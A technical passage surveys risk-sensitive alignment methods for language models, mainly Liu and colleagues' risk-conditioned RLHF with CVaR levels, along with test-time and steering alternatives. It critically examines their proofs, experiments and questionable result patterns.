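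Their method does not cover the variance, because the weight a variance penalty gives an outcome depends on the whole distribution. It could cover the Gini deviation. If $u$ is an outcome's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the mean minus λ times the Gini deviation gives that outcome the weight $1+\lambda-2\lambda u$. This is a valid rule for any λ between −1 and 1.

Random draws can also help when the policy can't see them, by adding variety during training. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) draws random weights on the outcomes each time a simulated vehicle chooses an action, and varies them less as training proceeds. The weights are equal on average, which is risk-neutral, and the paper proves that the bias from the draws vanishes over time. The vehicle becomes cautious only after training,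 when it judges each action by the least favourable weighting in a set. The paper reports fewer collisions and more completed tasks.

There appears to be no published work on language models that randomly draws weights on the mean and standard deviation of reward. The closest work is by Liu and colleagues, who randomly draw CVaR levels and give them to the model as an input.

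## Can one model be set to different risk attitudes after training?

A language model can take its risk level as an input, so an operator can make it more or less cautious without retraining. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an adjustable model scored almost as well as separate models trained for each level. The adjustment was less clearly useful, because on two of the three tasks a model trained only for the most cautious level did about as well at every level.

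### Training for several levels at once

Liu and colleagues call their method risk-conditioned RLHF. The input is the CVaR level α, the fraction of worst outcomes that counts. The objective averages over levels drawn at random during training:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G(x,y))\big],\qquad y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,\alpha).$$

Here $G$ is the KL-adjusted reward, and α is drawn uniformly from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The policy receives α as an input, so it can learn a different behaviour for each value. Without that input, it would have to learn one compromise for all five.

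CVaR is awkward to optimise directly because the reward threshold that marks off the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes changes with the policy. In the variational form of CVaR, this threshold is another variable to optimise, $t$, chosen to maximise $t-\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[(t-G)^+]$.

With rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 12 and α = 0.5, a threshold of 2 gives 2, thresholds of 4 and 6 both give 3, and a threshold of 12 gives 0. The maximum, 3, is the average of the two worst rewards. Raising $t$ slightly increases the first term, while the second subtracts $\Pr(G\le t)/\alpha$ times as much, so the two balance when a fraction α of the rewards lies at or below $t$. For a fixed $t$, the expression is an average of one score per response, so ordinary training methods can optimize it.

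The right threshold differs between prompts and levels, so a small neural network predicts it from both. Each training round has five steps.

1. The program draws eight prompts and a risk level for each.
2. The policy writes 32 responses to each prompt, with the level as an input.
3. The program computes $G$ for every response, and the network predicts a threshold $t$ for each prompt.
4. If fewer than a fraction α of the responses fall below the threshold, the update to the network raises it. If more do, the update lowers it.
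5. The update to the policy makes each response below the threshold less likely, with the weight $-\frac{1}{\alpha}(t-G+\beta)$.

After we subtract a baseline shared by all 32 responses, those above the threshold get a weight of zero. The weight includes an extra β because changing the policy also changes the KL penalty inside $G$. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, a response one point below the threshold gets −10.5, while responses one point and ten points above it both get 0. Only about three of the 32 responses fall below the threshold when α = 0.1.

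Liu and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds. They prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the model no longer improve the objective, though the policy at that point may not be the best one.

### A perfectly trained model would ignore its setting

The optimal policy under ordinary RLHF, $\pi^*$, is also optimal for this objective at every α. Under $\pi^*$, every response to a prompt has the same $G$, so CVaR equals the mean. No other policy can have a higher CVaR, because CVaR never exceeds the mean and no policy has a higher mean than $\pi^*$. A model that could represent $\pi^*$ and was trained all the way to it would therefore answer the same way at every risk setting.

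Real models stop well short of this optimum, and the CVaR level then affects which bad answers training corrects first. Any effect of the level depends on this shortfall, so it could shrink with longer training or a more flexible model. Applying CVaR to the reward alone and subtracting the KL penalty separately would avoid the problem, because the rewards still vary under $\pi^*$.

### Three ways to feed in the level

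The simplest way is to state the risk level in the prompt. Liu and colleagues train the model with a short text before each request that gives the value of α and explains what it means, for example that the model should minimise the average safety cost among the worst 20% of possible responses.

The other two ways change the model's parameters. One adjusts the final layer, which produces the probabilities of the next token. The other adjusts the attention layers, where the model combines information from different tokens. In both cases the original weights $W$ stay frozen, and training learns $K$ sets of small corrections to them:

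$$W_\alpha=W+\sum_{k=1}^{K}m_k(\alpha)\,\Delta W_k.$$

A small gating network turns α into the blending weights $m_k$, which are positive and add up to 1. Moving α from 0.2 to 0.4 changes the blend and therefore the whole distribution of answers.

Both parameter methods did better than text, and the attention version did slightly better than the final-layer version. With five sets of corrections, the attention version added only 0.74 million parameters to a 70-million-parameter model and lengthened training by about 8%.

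Liu and colleagues varied $K$, the number of sets of corrections, to see how much capacity the method needs. The run with one set also tests whether the policy needs α as an input, because the only blending weight is always 1 and the policy can't respond to α. On Safe-RLHF, where higher scores mean less harmful answers, one set scored 7.34 on the worst 20% of answers and 8.68 on the worst 80%, while five sets scored 8.54 and 9.19. Some of the gap may come from having a fifth as many trainable parameters, but it is also what one would expect if a policy learns only a compromise when α is drawn at random but hidden from it. Sixteen sets raised the average score by just 0.4%, and 32 sets did slightly worse than five.

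### How well the training levels cover the rest

A user may ask for a level that never came up in training, such as 0.2. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much the model can lose there. Write $V(\alpha)$ for the trained policy's value on the objective at level α, and $V^*(\alpha)$ for the best achievable value. Suppose the policy is within ε of the best at every training level, and neither curve changes by more than $L$ per unit of α. If the largest gap between neighbouring training levels is $h$, every unseen level α in the range has a training level $\alpha_i$ within $h$ of it, and

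$$V^*(\alpha)-V(\alpha)=\underbrace{V^*(\alpha)-V^*(\alpha_i)}_{\le Lh}+\underbrace{V^*(\alpha_i)-V(\alpha_i)}_{\le\varepsilon}+\underbrace{V(\alpha_i)-V(\alpha)}_{\le Lh}\le\varepsilon+2Lh.$$

The argument is sound, but the bound is too loose to be informative for these experiments. The paper's formula makes $L$ at least as large as the range of $G$ divided by the lowest training level, which is ten times the range when that level is 0.1. The gap $h$ is 0.2, so $2Lh$ is at least four times the range, while no policy can fall short of the best by more than the range itself. The nearest training level is never more than $h/2$ away, which halves the bound but still leaves it at least twice the range. Even with ε equal to zero, the training levels would have to be less than 0.05 apart for the paper's bound to be smaller than the range. The value of ε is also unknown, because the convergence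 result doesn't guarantee a good policy at the training levels.

The spacing of the training levels mattered little. A model trained on three levels (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9) scored within 0.05 of the five-level model at every unseen level on Safe-RLHF. A model trained on 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 was 0.18 behind at α = 0.8, about the size of the standard deviation between training runs. But this is an easy test of coverage, because the task hardly requires different behaviour at different levels.

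### Results at unseen levels

The main experiments used Pythia-70M and the same three tasks as the fixed-level tests: Safe-RLHF, film reviews and toxicity. The model generated 64 responses to each test prompt, and the score at level α is the average reward of the fraction α of responses with the lowest rewards. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Method | Safe-RLHF, α = 0.2 | Safe-RLHF, α = 0.8 | Film reviews, α = 0.2 | Film reviews, α = 0.8 |
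|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, level in prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Mixed outputs of two models | 7.20 | 8.54 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| One model trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| One model trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The risk-conditioned model nearly matches the separately trained ones in every column. The comparison slightly favors it, because the separate models were trained with the older risk-averse RLHF algorithm instead of Liu and colleagues' stronger one.

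Mixing outputs means averaging the scores that two fixed-level models give to each possible next token. Liu and colleagues illustrate its weakness with a cautious model that gives a safe response 98% of the time and a bold model that gives an unsafe response 98% of the time. Both give a balanced response 1% of the time. An even mixture multiplies the two models' probabilities, takes square roots and rescales, which raises the balanced response to only about 5%. The mixture therefore usually gives either the safe or the unsafe response, even if a balanced one would suit an intermediate level.

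The single model trained at α = 0.1 is a stronger baseline. On Safe-RLHF, it scores at most 0.06 below the risk-conditioned model at any of the four unseen levels, well within the standard deviation of about 0.2 between runs. On toxicity, where scores run from −1 to 0, it is at most 0.003 behind. An operator who used this model without ever adjusting it would therefore lose very little on either measure.

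The risk-conditioned model did somewhat better when the language model Gemma 4 31B was the judge. On Safe-RLHF, the best fixed-level model for each level won 41.5% to 47.3% of comparisons against it, and models trained separately for each level won 52.5% to 56.4%.

Film reviews are the only task where no model trained at a fixed risk level does well at both low and high α. The model trained at 0.1 falls behind at α = 0.8, the one trained at 0.9 falls far behind at α = 0.2, and the risk-conditioned model matches the better of the two at both settings. But at α = 0.8 it beats the 0.1 model by only 0.90 to 0.79, a gap smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.20 to 0.25). The risk-conditioned model's scores are also hard to reconcile with each other. No review can score above 1, so if the worst 80% average 0.90, the worst 20% must average at least 0.6. Yet at a more cautious setting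 of 0.46, the same model's worst 20% averaged only 0.50.

### What the setting changes

Liu and colleagues also varied the setting while always scoring the worst 20% of answers, which shows directly whether the input has any effect.

| Setting α | Safe-RLHF | Film reviews | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 8.42 | 0.65 | −0.106 |
| 0.22 | 8.48 | 0.65 | −0.108 |
| 0.34 | 7.12 | 0.58 | −0.123 |
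| 0.46 | 6.12 | 0.50 | −0.156 |

It clearly does. Settings below about 0.2 are hard to tell apart, and above that the worst answers steadily deteriorate.

The experiments don't show what a looser setting gives the user in return. Liu and colleagues want looser settings for casual conversation and creative writing, where too much caution can make answers less helpful or less varied, but they didn't measure helpfulness or variety. The scores at unseen levels also leave out the best fifth of answers, which a looser setting may improve.

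Their sample answers illustrate the problem. They asked a risk-conditioned version of Pythia-2.8B how to make a poison to kill one's boss. At α = 0.2 it refused and suggested talking to the boss or seeking legal advice, and the answer scored 4.53. At α = 0.8 it began by refusing, then added that any attempt should take place under a licensed professional's supervision. That answer scored −2.29 and was less safe without being more useful. These are single, selected answers, so they don't show how often this happens.

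### The results for larger models

Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with Pythia-2.8B on all three tasks and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Safe-RLHF. On Safe-RLHF at α = 0.2, the risk-conditioned version of Pythia scored 8.61 and the separately trained one 8.57. For Llama, the scores were 8.68 and 8.63. These results suggest that the method works just as well on models 40 and over 100 times larger.

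However, the comparison figures for the larger models follow those for Pythia-70M too closely to count as independent evidence. For Pythia-2.8B, all 84 averages for the untrained, prompted and fixed-level models equal the Pythia-70M averages plus a constant for each task (0.05 on Safe-RLHF, 0.01 on film reviews and 0.005 on toxicity). For Llama, the corresponding 28 figures are all between 0.11 and 0.13 higher than those for Pythia-70M. Separate training runs on such different models should not produce differences this regular, and the paper doesn't explain them. An untrained 70-million-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model already tuned to follow instructions also have surprisingly similar harmfulness scores (−2.83 and −2.70 at α = 0.2). The evidence for risk conditioning therefore comes mainly from the smallest model.

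### Adjusting risk without retraining

Other methods leave the model unchanged and control risk while it is producing an answer. The simplest is best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A single answer then has a mean reward of 0.5, and the worst tenth of answers average 0.05. Picking the best of four raises the mean to 0.8 and the average of the worst tenth to 0.45. Increasing $N$ takes more computation but makes a bad result less likely, provided that the reward model can recognise a bad answer.

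When the reward model is unreliable, the highest-scoring answer may be the one it overrates most. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) accounts for this by adjusting its selection rule for each prompt, between an optimistic rule that weights each candidate by an exponential of its score and a pessimistic rule that weights it by the score itself. At a temperature of 0.1, the optimistic rule is about 55 times as likely to choose an answer scoring 0.9 as one scoring 0.5, while the pessimistic rule is only 1.8 times as likely. The method estimates how strongly the candidates' scores cluster near the maximum, and moves towards the pessimistic rule when they cluster more. Hsu and colleagues report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

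This kind of caution protects against errors in the reward model, whereas Liu and colleagues' protects against the model's own worst answers. The scores determine the degree of caution, so a user cannot set it.

TRAM (Test-time Risk Adaptation with Mixture of Agents) does have a setting. Chehade, Bedi and colleagues (2026), in *TRAM*, start with several policies trained for different tasks without regard to risk. At each step, the program scores each policy's best action as

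$$\text{expected return}-c\times\text{risk of that policy},$$

and takes the highest-scoring action. If one policy offers a return of 10 with a risk of 4 and another a return of 8 with a risk of 1, the safer one wins once $c$ exceeds 2/3. The operator can change $c$, or even the definition of risk, without training anything, but can only choose among behaviours that the policies already have.

Risk can also be defined by something other than variance. Chehade and colleagues point out that an agent following a fixed path in a predictable world has no variance in its return, even if the path runs through a hazard. In a simulated navigation task, they defined risk by the time a policy spends near a barrier that appeared only after training. TRAM reduced the chance of hitting the barrier from 50% to 21%. In a separate test with new goals, a very large $c$ reduced the chance of hitting the barrier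 to 8.6%, but the agent reached its goal only 10% of the time. A policy retrained for that task for about 40 minutes reached its goal 99.7% of the time and hit the barrier in 24% of runs, against a target of 10%.

They also tried the idea on text, using two 7-billion-parameter models that take turns generating tokens. The score combined a reward model with a penalty for departing from a safe reference model. Choosing tokens by reward alone gave the highest reward-model score, but GPT-4 preferred the answers written with the penalty. Like the risk-aware version of DPO, the penalty limits drift from a reference model but does not control the spread of rewards.

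### Choosing between gambles

Some researchers instead use "risk preference" to mean whether a model picks a safe option or a gamble when offered both. A model that always recommends an 80% chance of \$4,000 over a certain \$3,000 favors a financial risk, but its answer never varies. Another model may always recommend the certain \$3,000 and still write explanations of very uneven quality. A change in which option a model prefers is therefore weak evidence about the spread of its own reward.

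The two meanings are the same when the gamble's payoff is the model's reward, as it may be for an agent that trades or books services. The gamble above has a mean of \$3,200 and a standard deviation of \$1,600, so the certain \$3,000 scores higher under a mean-std objective when λ exceeds 0.125.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tried to make models choose as a particular user would. Their target was a utility function, which in practice would come from surveying the user or company, and they generated the choices it implies. Showing a model up to 40 of these choices in its prompt did not help. Training on them with DPO worked much better. Six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then agreed with the target on about 85% to 98% of new choices. On a questionnaire, a model trained to seek risk became more willing to take financial risks but changed much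 less on health, ethics, recreation and social life.

A steering vector can change a model's risk attitude without further training. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct make 3,000 choices between gambles, worked out which gambles it favoured, and found the pattern of internal activity that best predicted this. Adding a multiple of this pattern, the steering vector, to the model's activity while it ran made it choose gambles more often, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. They also tried a vector built from words related to risk and safety, but it had little effect on these choices.

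### Who should choose the level?

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted procedure for choosing α. In other fields, people follow regulation or compare several candidate values, and studies of energy systems often use values from 0.1 down to 0.01. The strictest value in the language-model experiments was 0.1, the least strict in that range. With 64 responses per prompt, their tests also couldn't measure a value of 0.01 on a single prompt, since 1% of 64 is less than one.

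One suggestion is to infer the risk level by fitting a CVaR model to people's choices. This is most appropriate when the person choosing also bears the consequences. For example, someone who wants livelier film reviews can reasonably accept a few bad ones, but someone who asks for a poison recipe should not be able to set a higher risk tolerance, because the harm would fall on another person.

For this reason, Liu and colleagues want the operator to control the permitted range. In medical, legal and emergency use, they recommend restricting users to an interval that the operator has tested, recording the levels users choose, and keeping separate safety filters and human oversight. If the level is part of the prompt, a user can write text that contradicts it. Sending the level separately to the gating network keeps the operator in control, unless users can run the model themselves.

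A regulator would gain little by prescribing α. An α of 0.1 concentrates training on the worst tenth of answers but doesn't limit how bad they can be, so two models with the same setting can do very different amounts of harm. Requiring a minimum score for the worst answers to a specified set of prompts would be more direct, and the rule could apply to models with or without an adjustable setting. Checking compliance would take far more than 64 responses per prompt for harms that occur once in a thousand answers.
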